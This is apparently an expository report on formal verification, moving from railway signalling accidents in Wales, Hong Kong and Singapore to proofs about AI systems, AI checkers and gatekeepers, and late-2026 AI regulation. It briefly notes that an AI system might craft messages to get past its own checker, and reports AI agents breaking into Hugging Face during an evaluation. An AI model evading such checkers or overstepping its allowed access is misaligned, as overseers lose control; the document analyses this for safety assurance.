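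A proof of the code could have shown that the thread could stop, provided that it covered every possible content of the database. If engineers had assumed that the identifiers always match, the proof would have succeeded despite the fault. A proof of the system could have exposed the shared path, because D = H cannot be proved if the model allows any one thread to stop. A model in which all threads keep running would have hidden the problem. A much simpler test would also have worked, since stopping the thread in the laboratory reproduced the failure.

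*RAIB Report* (Stewart, 2024), a letter from Britain's rail regulator, confirms that since May 2022 the radio block centre has kept restrictions after a restart. Network Rail tested the new version, but the claim that it meets SIL 4 rests mainly on compliance with the development standards.

### Hong Kong's Tsuen Wan line, 2019

At 2:44 a.m. on 18 March 2019, two trains collided near Central station on a crossover, where trains change from one track to the other. The metro operator, MTR, was rehearsing equipment failures with a new CBTC system while the line was closed to passengers. The trains were travelling at 19 km/h and 31 km/h. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day.

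The *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), by Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), explains that most such systems have two zone controllers for each area, one in charge and one ready to replace it. MTR wanted a third in case both failed. The third controller did not copy everything from the others, so that a data error would not spread to it. It therefore had to rebuild some data when it took charge, including the list of conflict zones, which are places such as crossovers where trains' paths meet.

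A software change in July 2017 introduced a programming error, so the routine that rebuilt this list did not run. During the rehearsal, MTR simulated the failure of both main controllers, and the third took over. Its data contained no conflict zone at Central, so the automatic train protection let both trains onto the crossover.

The design documents named some kinds of data that the third controller did not copy, but they omitted the conflict zones. Reviewers who compared the program with the documents therefore had no indication that the list needed rebuilding. According to Tsang's *MTR Corp blames Thales for crash*, MTR's own investigation found that the supplier, Thales, had made three errors in implementing the 2017 change.

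EMSD's report does not mention formal proof. If engineers had proved only that the code matched its design documents, they could have missed the error for the same reason as the reviewers. They could have found it by proving a safety property of the finished code, but only if they worded the property carefully. Here are two versions, written for illustration:

```
Version 1   For every conflict zone in the controller's list,
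            at most one train has permission to enter it.

Version 2   For every crossover on the track plan,
            at most one train has permission to enter it.
```

When the list is empty, version 1 is true because there is no zone that could make it false, but version 2 is false as soon as both trains have permission to enter the crossover at Central. If the model had included the third controller's takeover, a solver checking version 2 could have found a counterexample in which the two main controllers fail, the third takes over and both trains receive permission. A proof about one controller in normal operation would not cover the faulty routine.

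Testing could have found this error too, so a proof would have made up for a missing test. EMSD reproduced the collision on simulators with the same software, but neither the factory tests nor the site tests had fully covered conflicting routes after the loss of both main controllers.

The independent safety assessor had warned MTR about the software in October 2018, and again in February and March 2019. It did not believe the system fully met the standards, and it thought an unsafe incident was unacceptably likely. MTR postponed the opening by six months but continued the rehearsals. The assessor's contract covered safety before passenger service, but not whether the system was ready for tests with trains. An independent software audit, planned for February, was also unfinished. EMSD thought the audit might have found the error, though its consultants doubted it.

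EMSD concluded that MTR should avoid relying too much on its contractor. RTHK's *New Tsuen Wan Line signalling system to go live Mar 15* (2026) reported that every train had completed at least 200 kilometres of test runs with the new system. A train travelling at 30 km/h covers 200 kilometres in less than seven hours, which is long enough to reveal common faults but unlikely to reveal a rare combination of faults. MTR has since completed the changeover, and The Standard's *MTR completes Tsuen Wan Line new signalling system switch services unaffected* mentions only minor difficulties, such as trains stopping slightly out of position.

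### Joo Koon, Singapore, 2017

On 15 November 2017, a train at Joo Koon station moved forward automatically and hit a stationary train in front of it, injuring 37 people. In *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*, Khaw (2018) blamed the software logic of the new CBTC system, also from Thales, which could not handle a particular combination of failures. That combination arose because the line was using two signalling systems at once, with CBTC on a new extension and the old system on the rest of the line.

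Land Transport Guru's *Joo Koon Train Collision*, an enthusiasts' page based on official press conferences, gives the most detailed sequence of events. That morning, the front train developed a fault in its CBTC equipment, probably a broken connection between the computers at its two ends. CBTC then recorded it as three cars long instead of six. A second layer of protection should have limited the train to 18 km/h after such a fault, but the train lost this protection when it passed a track circuit that engineers had not yet converted for CBTC. The old system was in control there, so the train ran normally and the driver saw no warning.

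The fault appeared once the train reached the part of the line under CBTC control, and staff emptied it at Joo Koon. While the platform doors were open, the signalling treated the whole platform as occupied, and the next train stopped 36 metres behind. This protection ended when the driver closed the doors. The rear train started moving and hit the front one at about 16 km/h.

Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA) gave a consistent preliminary account. As Malay Mail (2017) reported, the rear train misjudged the distance because the system took the front train for a three-car one. The earlier spacing example shows how this can happen even if the program calculates correctly. Assume that each car is 23 metres long, that the recorded train lacks its three rear cars, and that the safety margin is 50 metres:

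| | According to the computer | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the train ahead | 105 m | 36 m |
| Longest advance the rule allows | 55 m | None |

The program grants 55 metres, and the trains collide after 36.

*Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (2018) states that the protection was removed only because the failures occurred in a specific order, which Thales had not anticipated. If staff had known this was possible, the driver of the rear train could have switched to manual control. LTA's *Financial Penalties Imposed on SMRT for Two Rail Incidents* states that the operator, SMRT, did not cause the collision. Thales corrected the software logic and, as Torque reported, modified the incompatible circuit. LTA also separated the extension from the rest of the line until both used CBTC.

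None of these official statements mentions formal proof. Proving the code against its specification would probably not have helped, because the specification, like the code, seems not to have covered this combination of failures. A proof of the whole system could have helped if the model had included the broken connection, the unconverted circuit and the handover between the two signalling systems. To show that the recorded rear of a train is never ahead of its real rear, engineers would have had to assume that the recorded length is right or that a second protection stays active. Somebody could then have asked what might remove that protection. But a team that had not thought of the old circuits might have assumed that every circuit was compatible.

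Even a counterexample might not have led to a correction. When RATP's engineers analysed another CBTC system, the supplier dismissed some of their counterexamples as too improbable. The Joo Koon collision also required several unlikely conditions, and they occurred during an ordinary morning rush hour.

### Which faults could proof have caught?

These judgements are inferences from the published causes, since nobody has reported trying to prove the three systems afterwards:

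| Incident | Proof of the code | Proof of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Cambrian line | Could expose the stopped thread, if it allowed for corrupted data | Could expose the shared data path, if it allowed a thread to stop |
| Tsuen Wan line | Could expose the missing conflict zones, if the property covered every crossover | Could show that the third controller needed the list, but not that the code failed to build it |
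| Joo Koon | Probably not | Could expose the lost protection, if it included the old circuits and the on-board fault |

No source presents any of the three incidents as a failure of proof, but the incidents cannot show that proved systems fail less often. If nine in ten signalling systems had no proof and proof made no difference to safety, three incidents chosen at random would all involve unproved systems about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73). It is also uncertain whether the systems in these three incidents were unproved.

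CLEARSY had proved the design of another Thales CBTC system, on New York's Flushing line, but that proof did not extend to Singapore or Hong Kong. Thales tailors the software logic to each metro (Khaw, 2019, *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*). Hong Kong's third controller and Singapore's mixture of old and new signalling were local features, so engineers would have had to add them to the model and repeat the affected proofs.

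Some failures lie outside a safety proof because they only stop the trains. In October 2018, four Hong Kong lines suffered signalling faults on the same morning. EMSD's *Highlights of RB's work* explains that two suppliers' systems reset their software counters differently and could no longer synchronise. Service recovered after MTR disconnected the lines and restarted all the computers. EMSD does not say whether anyone had proved either system, but a proof that trains never collide would not have ruled out this fault, because stopped trains do not violate that property.

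## What can be proved about an AI system, and against what specification?

Every railway proof described so far concerns rules that engineers wrote, either in code or in relay circuits. Most current AI systems depend on a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer changes the parameters until the formula's outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes the network's rules, so there is no detailed specification to check it against.

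Someone who claims to have proved an AI system safe could mean one of three very different things. Take a driverless train that uses a camera to detect obstacles:

| Subject of the proof | Example | What somebody has to write down |
|---|---|---|
| The network | Small changes to this photograph never change the detector's answer | A range of inputs and a condition on the output |
| The ordinary software around it | If the detector reports an obstacle or stops responding, the program orders braking | A specification, as for any train controller |
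| The effects on the world | The train never hits a person | A definition of harm, and a model of trains, people and weather |

### Bounding the output of a network

A network consists of simple units called neurons. A common type, ReLU, passes a number on if it is positive and gives zero otherwise, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. This tiny network has two of them:

```
output = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)
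```

Suppose both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 0.3. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, works out the range of each part in turn:

```
x1 − x2          between −0.2 and 0.2
ReLU(x1 − x2)    between 0 and 0.2
x2 − x1          between −0.2 and 0.2
ReLU(x2 − x1)    between 0 and 0.2
output           between 0 and 0.4
```

The output is indeed never above 0.4, but that does not prove the property. To reach 0.4, both neurons would have to give 0.2 at once, so x1 would have to be both larger and smaller than x2. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats the neurons separately. Splitting the problem by the sign of x1 − x2 solves it:

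```
If x1 ≥ x2:    output = (x1 − x2) + 0 ≤ 0.2
If x1 < x2:    output = 0 + (x2 − x1) ≤ 0.2
```

The output reaches 0.2 when x1 is 0.6 and x2 is 0.4, so this is the true maximum, and the property holds.

Two cases are enough here because both neurons depend on the same difference. In general, each neuron whose input could have either sign can double the number of cases. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, which is also the number of states of an interlocking with 300 relays.

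Verification tools avoid checking most of these cases by using the input ranges to determine signs. If x1 is between 0.5 and 0.6 and x2 is between 0.4 and 0.5, then x1 − x2 cannot be negative, and the intervals alone give an upper bound of 0.2. A wider range of inputs leaves more signs undecided, so it is much easier to prove something about tiny changes to an input than about large ones.

The best tools also replace intervals with straight lines. Between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) is never above the line 0.5z + 0.1. If z is x1 − x2, the output is at most (0.5z + 0.1) + (−0.5z + 0.1). The z terms cancel and leave 0.2, the exact answer, without splitting any neuron into cases. In a larger network the lines are usually too loose somewhere, so the tool splits one neuron into two cases, calculates new bounds for each, and continues only with the cases it has not settled. This procedure is called branch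 and bound.

### What the tools can handle

Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give the latest results. Eleven teams submitted tools, three more than the number that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported for the previous year. The 2026 networks had between about 100 and 138 million parameters. This selection shows how the properties vary:

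| Task of the network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling a simulated drone | 275 | The drone stays stable within a given region |
| Advising aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | The advice obeys a rule for a given range of aircraft states |
| Classifying small photographs with a vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
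| Recognising objects in a room | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The label stays the same if the camera moves by, for example, 0.01 millimetres |
| Classifying larger photographs | 138 million | The label stays the same under small changes to between one and all 150,528 colour values |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. This doesn't mean that tools can verify 94% of the networks people use, because the competitors proposed many of the tasks themselves and simplified some of the networks to make verification possible. The vision transformers, for instance, have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of photographs correctly.

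The aircraft and drone properties come closest to railway practice, because their inputs are physical quantities and an engineer can say which outputs are wrong. The image properties are much weaker. A camera on a moving train shakes by far more than 0.01 millimetres, and a label may be wrong even if it never changes.

Many correct answers also lack a proof. One network in the competition classified 83.54% of a set of test photographs correctly. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.04% of the photographs that the answer was correct and would stay the same if each colour value changed by up to 2/255. The tool reached its time limit of 1,000 seconds on another 6.58%.

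Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. One newcomer did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, had no recorded errors, although its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as Jacquel used Coq to check Zenon's proofs.

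Rounding is another problem, because many tools reason about exact numbers while a computer rounds after each step. An output very close to the limit may therefore fall on either side of it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing library, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that results which ignore rounding are irrelevant to real networks. At least one competing tool, PyRAT, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Hatfield-Dodds's other objection, that even a small language model has far more parameters (a few billion) than these tools can usefully verify, is harder to answer.

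The competition includes a language task, but the network it verifies has only about 4,000 parameters. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which the small network uses to classify the sentence, for example as a user asking whether the chatbot is a robot. The tool tries to prove that the network gives the right answer for every point in a box that contains several rewordings of one sentence. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and a rewording that nobody thought of may lie outside the box.

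### A camera in place of the driver

Driverless metros such as Meteor run on closed lines, where platform doors help keep people off the track. On an open main line, someone or something has to watch for people, animals and cars, and a neural network that interprets camera images is the obvious candidate.

The European software standard, EN 50716, discourages this by rating AI as "not recommended" at SIL 1 to 4. A supplier may still use AI if it records its reasons, although *AI in Railway Software*, a page by the vendor Critical Software, calls the rating a prohibition. The rating appears in a table about the architecture of safety-related software. According to BSI, the British standards body, the table makes no recommendation for software below SIL 1, and the planned amendment should make clear that the table does not strictly apply to support tools. The draft from CENELEC also covers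 generative AI in software development. It would make it easier to use AI to write signalling software, but not to use a neural network to control the brakes.

CLEARSY (2026) points out a more basic obstacle, which is that EN 50128 and its successor require every part of the software to match its detailed specification. Nobody can tell from a trained network's design which algorithm it follows, so systematic errors always remain possible.

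The German research project safe.trAIn tried to build a safety argument for a driverless regional train without such a specification. According to *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), the project wanted to link what is known about the network's behaviour and training data to the safety requirements in EN 50126, the railway standard for the safety of whole systems. The paper also states that nobody had solved the general problem of assuring the safety of a driverless train on unrestricted lines.

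*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) applies the project's method to one component, a network that marks which pixels of a camera image belong to the track. Engineers start from a list of known weaknesses of AI. They explain why each one matters for the train, divide it into goals, turn the goals into checkable requirements, and collect evidence for each requirement. In a hypothetical case, the concern might be that the network misses the track when the sun is low. The requirement could be that it finds 99% of the track pixels in images with the sun near the horizon, and the evidence would be a test on several thousand such images.

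An assessor can follow an argument like this and see where the evidence is thin. But it rests on measurements from a sample, so at SIL 4 it has the same weakness as any other testing.

Why not write a formal specification for the obstacle detector? An attempt might look like this:

```
For every image x:
    if x shows a person on the track ahead,
    then detector(x) = obstacle
```

Only the second half is precise. A computer receives an image as a list of brightness values, and nobody can say in terms of those values which lists show a person. An engineer who could do so would already have a detector and would not need to train one. Signalling avoids this difficulty because a track circuit reduces "the section is occupied" to whether a relay has current.

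Researchers therefore ask people to label photographs, then prove that the system's answer stays the same for all images very close to each one. A thousand such proofs cover only the images near a thousand photographs, so they leave out a person in a posture, costume or snowstorm that none of the photographs shows.

Recognising the person is also only part of the task. *Beyond object identification* (2024) gives the example of a train entering a station. An AI system may identify the objects on the platform as people with high confidence, but the danger depends on whether one of them is about to step onto the track. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) lists what is needed to predict a collision, including the obstacle's distance, its likely path and the person's intentions. The system also needs information on which way the points ahead are set, because a person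 on the neighbouring track may be in no danger.

To be sure of stopping in time, a train would have to brake before it was clear whether a person near the line would step onto it. At 100 km/h, with braking of 0.7 metres per second squared, a train needs about 550 metres to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in 20 seconds, long enough for a person walking at 1.5 metres per second to cover 30 metres. A specification that excluded every collision would therefore require the train to brake for anyone within 30 metres of the line, including passengers waiting on a platform.

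A railway could instead require the detector to do at least as well as a human driver. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, explain that European rules allow a simpler approval if the new system has similar functions and interfaces to the driver it replaces. Hardly anybody had published measurements of how well drivers detect obstacles, so the paper adds 711 from controlled experiments that varied the speed and the size and colour of the obstacles. Matching human drivers is a usable specification, but showing that a detector meets it requires statistical evidence, which a theorem prover cannot provide.

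### Proving the software around the network

Even if nobody can specify the network, engineers can still prove correct the program that decides what to do with its output. CLEARSY calls it "very difficult even impossible" to turn a trained network into a verifiable algorithm, and proposes instead to train the network to give results that a conventional safety controller can check against the original inputs. For example, a network that reports a clear track might have to supply laser reflections from both rails for the next 600 metres. A short program, developed in B to SIL 4, could check that the reflections are genuine and have no gaps.

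The proof would show that the train continues only if the rails are visible. The claim that visible rails mean nobody is standing between them is an assumption about the world, like the assumption that two axles never slip together undetected.

*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train Systems* (2024) describes a test of similar ideas on a simulated train whose AI component recognises signals. The controller is a B model. A "safety shield" lists where signals should be, and if the AI component finds no signal at one of these positions, the train stops before that position. A separate checker examines the signals the AI component reports.

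Without the shield and the checker, every run was safe, but only because the train stopped at the first stop signal that the AI component wrongly reported and went no further. With the shield, the train was safe in 63.0% to 82.8% of runs, depending on the set-up. In some situations the shield did not apply, and the train could still run past a missed signal. The checker could also reject a real stop signal, so the researchers tried leaving stop signals unchecked.

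These results come from a research prototype with a detector that its developers call imperfect, and they would improve with a better one. They still show that a formal model of the controller cannot make up for missing information about the track.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, specialists in the safety of critical systems, make the most developed case for concentrating on the system around the AI component in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They argue that testing alone cannot show that a system fails at most once in a billion demands, so engineers must also understand almost completely how it works. Engineers understand conventional software that well, but not a trained network. They therefore propose treating the network as untrusted and surrounding it with simpler systems that check it while it runs.

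Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call this the "safe use of AI", as opposed to "safe AI". Its advantage is that the assurance no longer depends on how the network reaches its answers. A supplier could retrain the network without repeating the proof of the checker, provided that the checker does not rely on any assumptions about the network.

They acknowledge that a checker often has to perceive the world too. A self-driving car needs AI to see other cars, and so does any device meant to notice when the car has missed one. They suggest layering checkers, with conventional software at the bottom, and making each checker as different as possible from what it checks.

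*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight* (2023) takes this approach for driverless freight trains, using several detection channels that are meant to fail independently. As on the Cambrian line, a shared cause can remove most of the benefit of having more than one channel. Suppose each of two channels misses one obstacle in 1,000. If a tenth of the first channel's misses happen in fog that also blinds the second, both miss about one obstacle in 10,000, instead of the one in a million expected if they failed independently.

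An AI system's output is easier to check when there is a precise definition of a correct result. The proofs that AI systems now write for ordinary software are the best case, because a small proof checker can reject every invalid one. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that for AI agents that do general office work, it is hard even to say what a correct result is.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal would cover the effects on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests can never show a powerful AI system to be safe enough, because testers may overlook a dangerous behaviour and the system's own actions may create situations that nobody tested. They propose three components:

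| Component | What it contains | Equivalent in the Flushing line proof |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings | The Event-B model of trains, brakes and signals |
| Safety specification | A mathematical description of which effects are acceptable | No collision, derailment or overspeed |
| Verifier | Produces a certificate that the system meets the specification in the world model | Atelier B's prover |

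A proof about code alone can show only how a program's outputs relate to its inputs. To prove an outcome, such as trains never colliding, engineers also need a model of the program's surroundings, as they did in New York.

The guarantee can be a proof that covers all inputs, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or, more weakly, an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation. But the world model has to include every future effect that matters for the specification, or at least make cautious assumptions about those effects. Bloomfield and Rushby call these proposals speculative.

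Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes the most detailed case against proposals to prove AI systems safe. Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has exact rules for the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, a formal tool checked its software for internal faults but did not cover the landing itself. The paper cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions to software.

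Dickson also thinks that the AI threats people fear most are too complicated to model. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, one might have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes. Even a perfect model would need data about its starting state, and scientists had mapped only about a millionth of a human brain. Finally, a customer cannot easily tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them, and this is even harder for a chatbot on a distant server.

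Hatfield-Dodds makes the central objection that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world, and he would rather spend that time asking directly what could go wrong.

The railway evidence supports part of this criticism. Dickson writes that no physically deployed system has a guarantee of the kind proposed. The Flushing line comes close, since its proof shows that trains cannot collide if the assumptions about brakes, wheels and staff are true. But this guarantee is about a model, as Dickson says all such guarantees must be. The proof was still worthwhile in New York because it replaced a vague question about safety with a book of assumptions that brake specialists and signalling engineers could check one at a time. It is not clear who could check the assumptions in a model of human society.

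In a published reply, defenders of the framework accept that the guarantee concerns a model but deny that the model must be exact. A model that only places a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. Railway engineers do the same when they put the measured front of a train ahead of its real front. The defenders add that a guarantee may cover a short period, after which the system needs a new one, and that monitors can compare the model with reality and switch to a backup if the two differ.

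Caution can also rule out safe or useful actions. The earlier spacing program refused a safe advance of 45 metres, which would delay a metro train by a few seconds. The defenders suggest ruling out dangerous viruses by rejecting any genetic sequence whose proteins might help it enter a human cell, but they concede that this would also block some useful gene therapies. The obstacle detector that brakes for everyone within 30 metres is likewise too cautious for any railway to buy.

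Both critics attack the idea of proving that a DNA sequence is harmless to humans, but a comment beneath Dickson's post points out that one of the original proposals was narrower, a synthesis machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That claim concerns ordinary software and hardware that compare an order with a list. Biologists would have to write the list, just as signalling engineers write a control table, and the proof would not show that the list is complete.

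The approach's defenders do not expect it to work for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify. They recommend it for well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains.

### Why ARIA changed its programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the British government's research agency ARIA. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, first author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal. The plan was to show AI systems controlling physical processes under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

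ARIA changed this plan twice. In November 2025 it stopped the strand that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking formal models.

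ARIA then cancelled the planned second phase of applications to physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus. Existing projects on physical systems could continue to their scheduled end. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA changed the plan because it had assumed that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, and events had disproved this. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives another reason in the revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

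Neither reason is a technical failure of world models, so the change does not show that guarantees about physical systems are impossible. But it moves most of the new work towards software, where engineers can describe a system's surroundings far more exactly. Dalrymple's favourite demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and similar sites. The plan still lists energy grids and transport signalling among possible later applications. Like Lim and colleagues, Ammann expects specifications and assumptions to need the most careful human review.

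### Four conditions from the railway

Railway proofs worked under four technical conditions. Somebody could write the specification, the surroundings were limited, the system had a safe state to fall back to, and the safety-critical part was small enough to prove. AI systems meet these conditions to very different degrees, depending on what the proof is about:

| Condition | A property of the network | The ordinary software around it | The effects on the world |
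|---|---|---|---|
| Writable specification | Yes for physical quantities; for images, only close to labelled examples | Yes | Only if harm has a precise definition |
| Limited surroundings | Yes on paper, but real inputs may fall outside the proved range | Yes, if it deals only with known equipment | Largely on a closed metro, but not on an open line or the internet |
| Safe state | The network has none of its own | Yes, if the whole system can stop | Depends on the task |
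| Small critical core | No, because any parameter may affect the answer | Yes, unless checking requires perception | Only if every action passes through a small checker |

The ordinary software is the best candidate for proof, and it resembles what railways already verify. The signaller at Pachl's junction can request any route, but the interlocking grants only safe ones, so nobody has to prove anything about the signaller. An AI system could take the signaller's place without weakening the proof of the interlocking, as long as it had no other way to move the points.

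Whether a system has a safe state deserves more attention in the debate. If a check fails on a railway, the train stops and its passengers are delayed. Operators cannot make a power grid safe by shutting it down, because a blackout is itself a disaster. Ammann describes arrangements in which a monitor hands control to a simpler backup controller, but the monitor has to act while the backup can still recover, so engineers must also prove that the backup can recover from that point. Some actions leave no safe state to return to. An AI agent cannot take back a message it has sent or dangerous instructions it has published, so the check must come before the action.

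Limited surroundings may be the hardest condition to transfer, because an AI system may face opponents who look for gaps in a proof, while railways mostly face accidental faults such as rust and worn brakes. An assumption that fails by chance once in a billion hours is good enough for a train, but an attacker who knows about it may be able to make it fail on the first day. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to face such opponents, human or artificial, and the AI system behind the checker could be one of them. Its checker would need a proof that covers every message the system could send, including those designed to get past the checker.

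## Who would require, check and accept proofs about AI?

The railway's proofs also depended on six institutional arrangements: a buyer able to demand a proof and judge it, a standard that named the technique, an assessor who could withhold approval, rules for evidence about tools, products that changed slowly, and independent investigation of incidents. At the end of 2026, AI had parts of most of these, but none was complete.

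### A buyer who can judge a proof

RATP ordered each control system for a particular line, could refuse it, and had staff who could read the supplier's proofs. A company that subscribes to a chatbot gets the same model as millions of other customers. The company cannot see the model's parameters and has little power to demand anything.

It may not be clear what such a customer should ask for. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, point out that hazards lie in a system's surroundings. The US aviation regulator therefore certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, and judges software only as part of a particular airplane. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know where customers will use it, so most safety requirements have to come from whoever builds the application.

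Some buyers could therefore require proofs themselves. A grid operator that commissions a control system built around an AI model knows its own switches and power lines. It could write into the tender that every command from the model must pass through a proved checker before reaching a switch, and the model's developer would not have to cooperate. The operator would need engineers who can review the specification, but it could train them during the project, as RATP did with most of its experts during its first. Buyers like this could exist within a few years, but they are unlikely for general chatbots.

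### Standards and laws in late 2026

The EU's AI Act sets the strictest rules for "high-risk" AI systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, EU legislators postponed these rules in May 2026, partly because the supporting standards were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products other EU safety laws already cover.

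The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness but does not require formal proof. It leaves the detail to harmonised standards. A system that conforms to one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, so a standard that listed proof among its accepted methods would give suppliers a reason to use it. CENELEC, which also publishes the railway standards, is writing these with its sister body CEN. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard came out in October 2026 and covers quality management, or how a provider organises its work. The rest are still in development, so CEN and CENELEC could still list proof as an accepted method. The European Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models by October.

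The international bodies ISO and IEC name the technique more explicitly. ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, explains how to select and apply formal methods to prove that a neural network is robust, which is the kind of property the yearly verification competition tests. ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, covers functional safety and AI, and sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can handle the first class, additional methods can make up for the gaps in the second, and no known set of methods is enough for the third. As a technical report it contains no requirements, though a planned specification, TS 22440, is meant to add some. Nobody has to follow any of these documents unless a law or contract requires it.

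The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, would make the largest AI developers hire licensed "independent verification organizations". Each organisation would propose its own methods when applying for a licence, and an official in the Department of Commerce would decide whether those methods were adequate. Fathom, which supports the bill, praises it for not fixing one testing method in law. An organisation could therefore propose formal proof, but the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) does not mention this option.

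Under the bill, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This would be hard to prove, because a theorem prover can't determine whether the benefit of a possible cancer drug outweighs the risk of a possible cyberattack. A proof could support one step of the argument, for instance that a server never sends out the model's parameters through a particular connection.

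Two other proposals focus on stopping models rather than on evidence. Reuters (2026) reported on an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let federal authorities halt AI models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would grant a similar power and impose a duty of care on AI companies. None of these proposals had become law. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 11 AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor.

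### Who could withhold approval?

A new railway line cannot open until an authority accepts the safety evidence. But under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, providers of most listed high-risk systems assess their own compliance.

The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would be independent but could not block a model. If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding or up to 90 days on a full one. Renewing a 90-day order would require a new finding. If the developer objected, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

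This reverses the railway's default, under which a signalling supplier cannot open the line without enough evidence and so has a strong reason to produce good evidence. An AI developer that lacked such evidence could carry on until an official showed that its model was dangerous.

Under the bill, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and the developer had ignored its advice. A verifier facing that risk might well want a proof of whatever can be proved.

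Approval also has to come early enough to cover testing. Hong Kong's two trains collided during a rehearsal, which the assessor's contract didn't cover. Similarly, in July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. An approval required only before release would have come too late. The FRONTIER Act would also cover internal use.

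An assessor with real power does not necessarily need proofs. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft has crashed because its software failed to meet its specification, although the industry relies mainly on code reviews, analysis and testing. They trace the accidents to requirements that missed a hazard, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where engineers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. They divide safety work on such systems into eight steps and find that the guaranteed safe AI proposal addresses three. The missing steps include hazard analysis and checking that the safety requirements deal with every hazard, which they consider the hardest and most likely to go wrong. An AI assessor who required a proof but skipped those two steps would be checking that the system meets its specification, which aviation already does well.

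### Rules for evidence about tools

The newest AI-written proofs come with small checkers, an advantage the railways didn't have in the 1990s. But assessors still need a rule for deciding which tools require evidence, and how much. The railway's three tool classes could serve as a first draft.

Assessors would have to deal with one unfamiliar tool, an AI system that reads a program and writes a mathematical model of it. In railway terms it belongs to class T2, like a prover, but it makes errors much more often than an assessor would expect of a T2 tool. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude to model how Etcd, a database, keeps its copies consistent. Claude's model passed every formal check, but it was essentially the textbook version of the algorithm and had little to do with Etcd's code. Mathematical models written by leading AI systems scored close to 100%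 for correct syntax but about 46% for matching the code.

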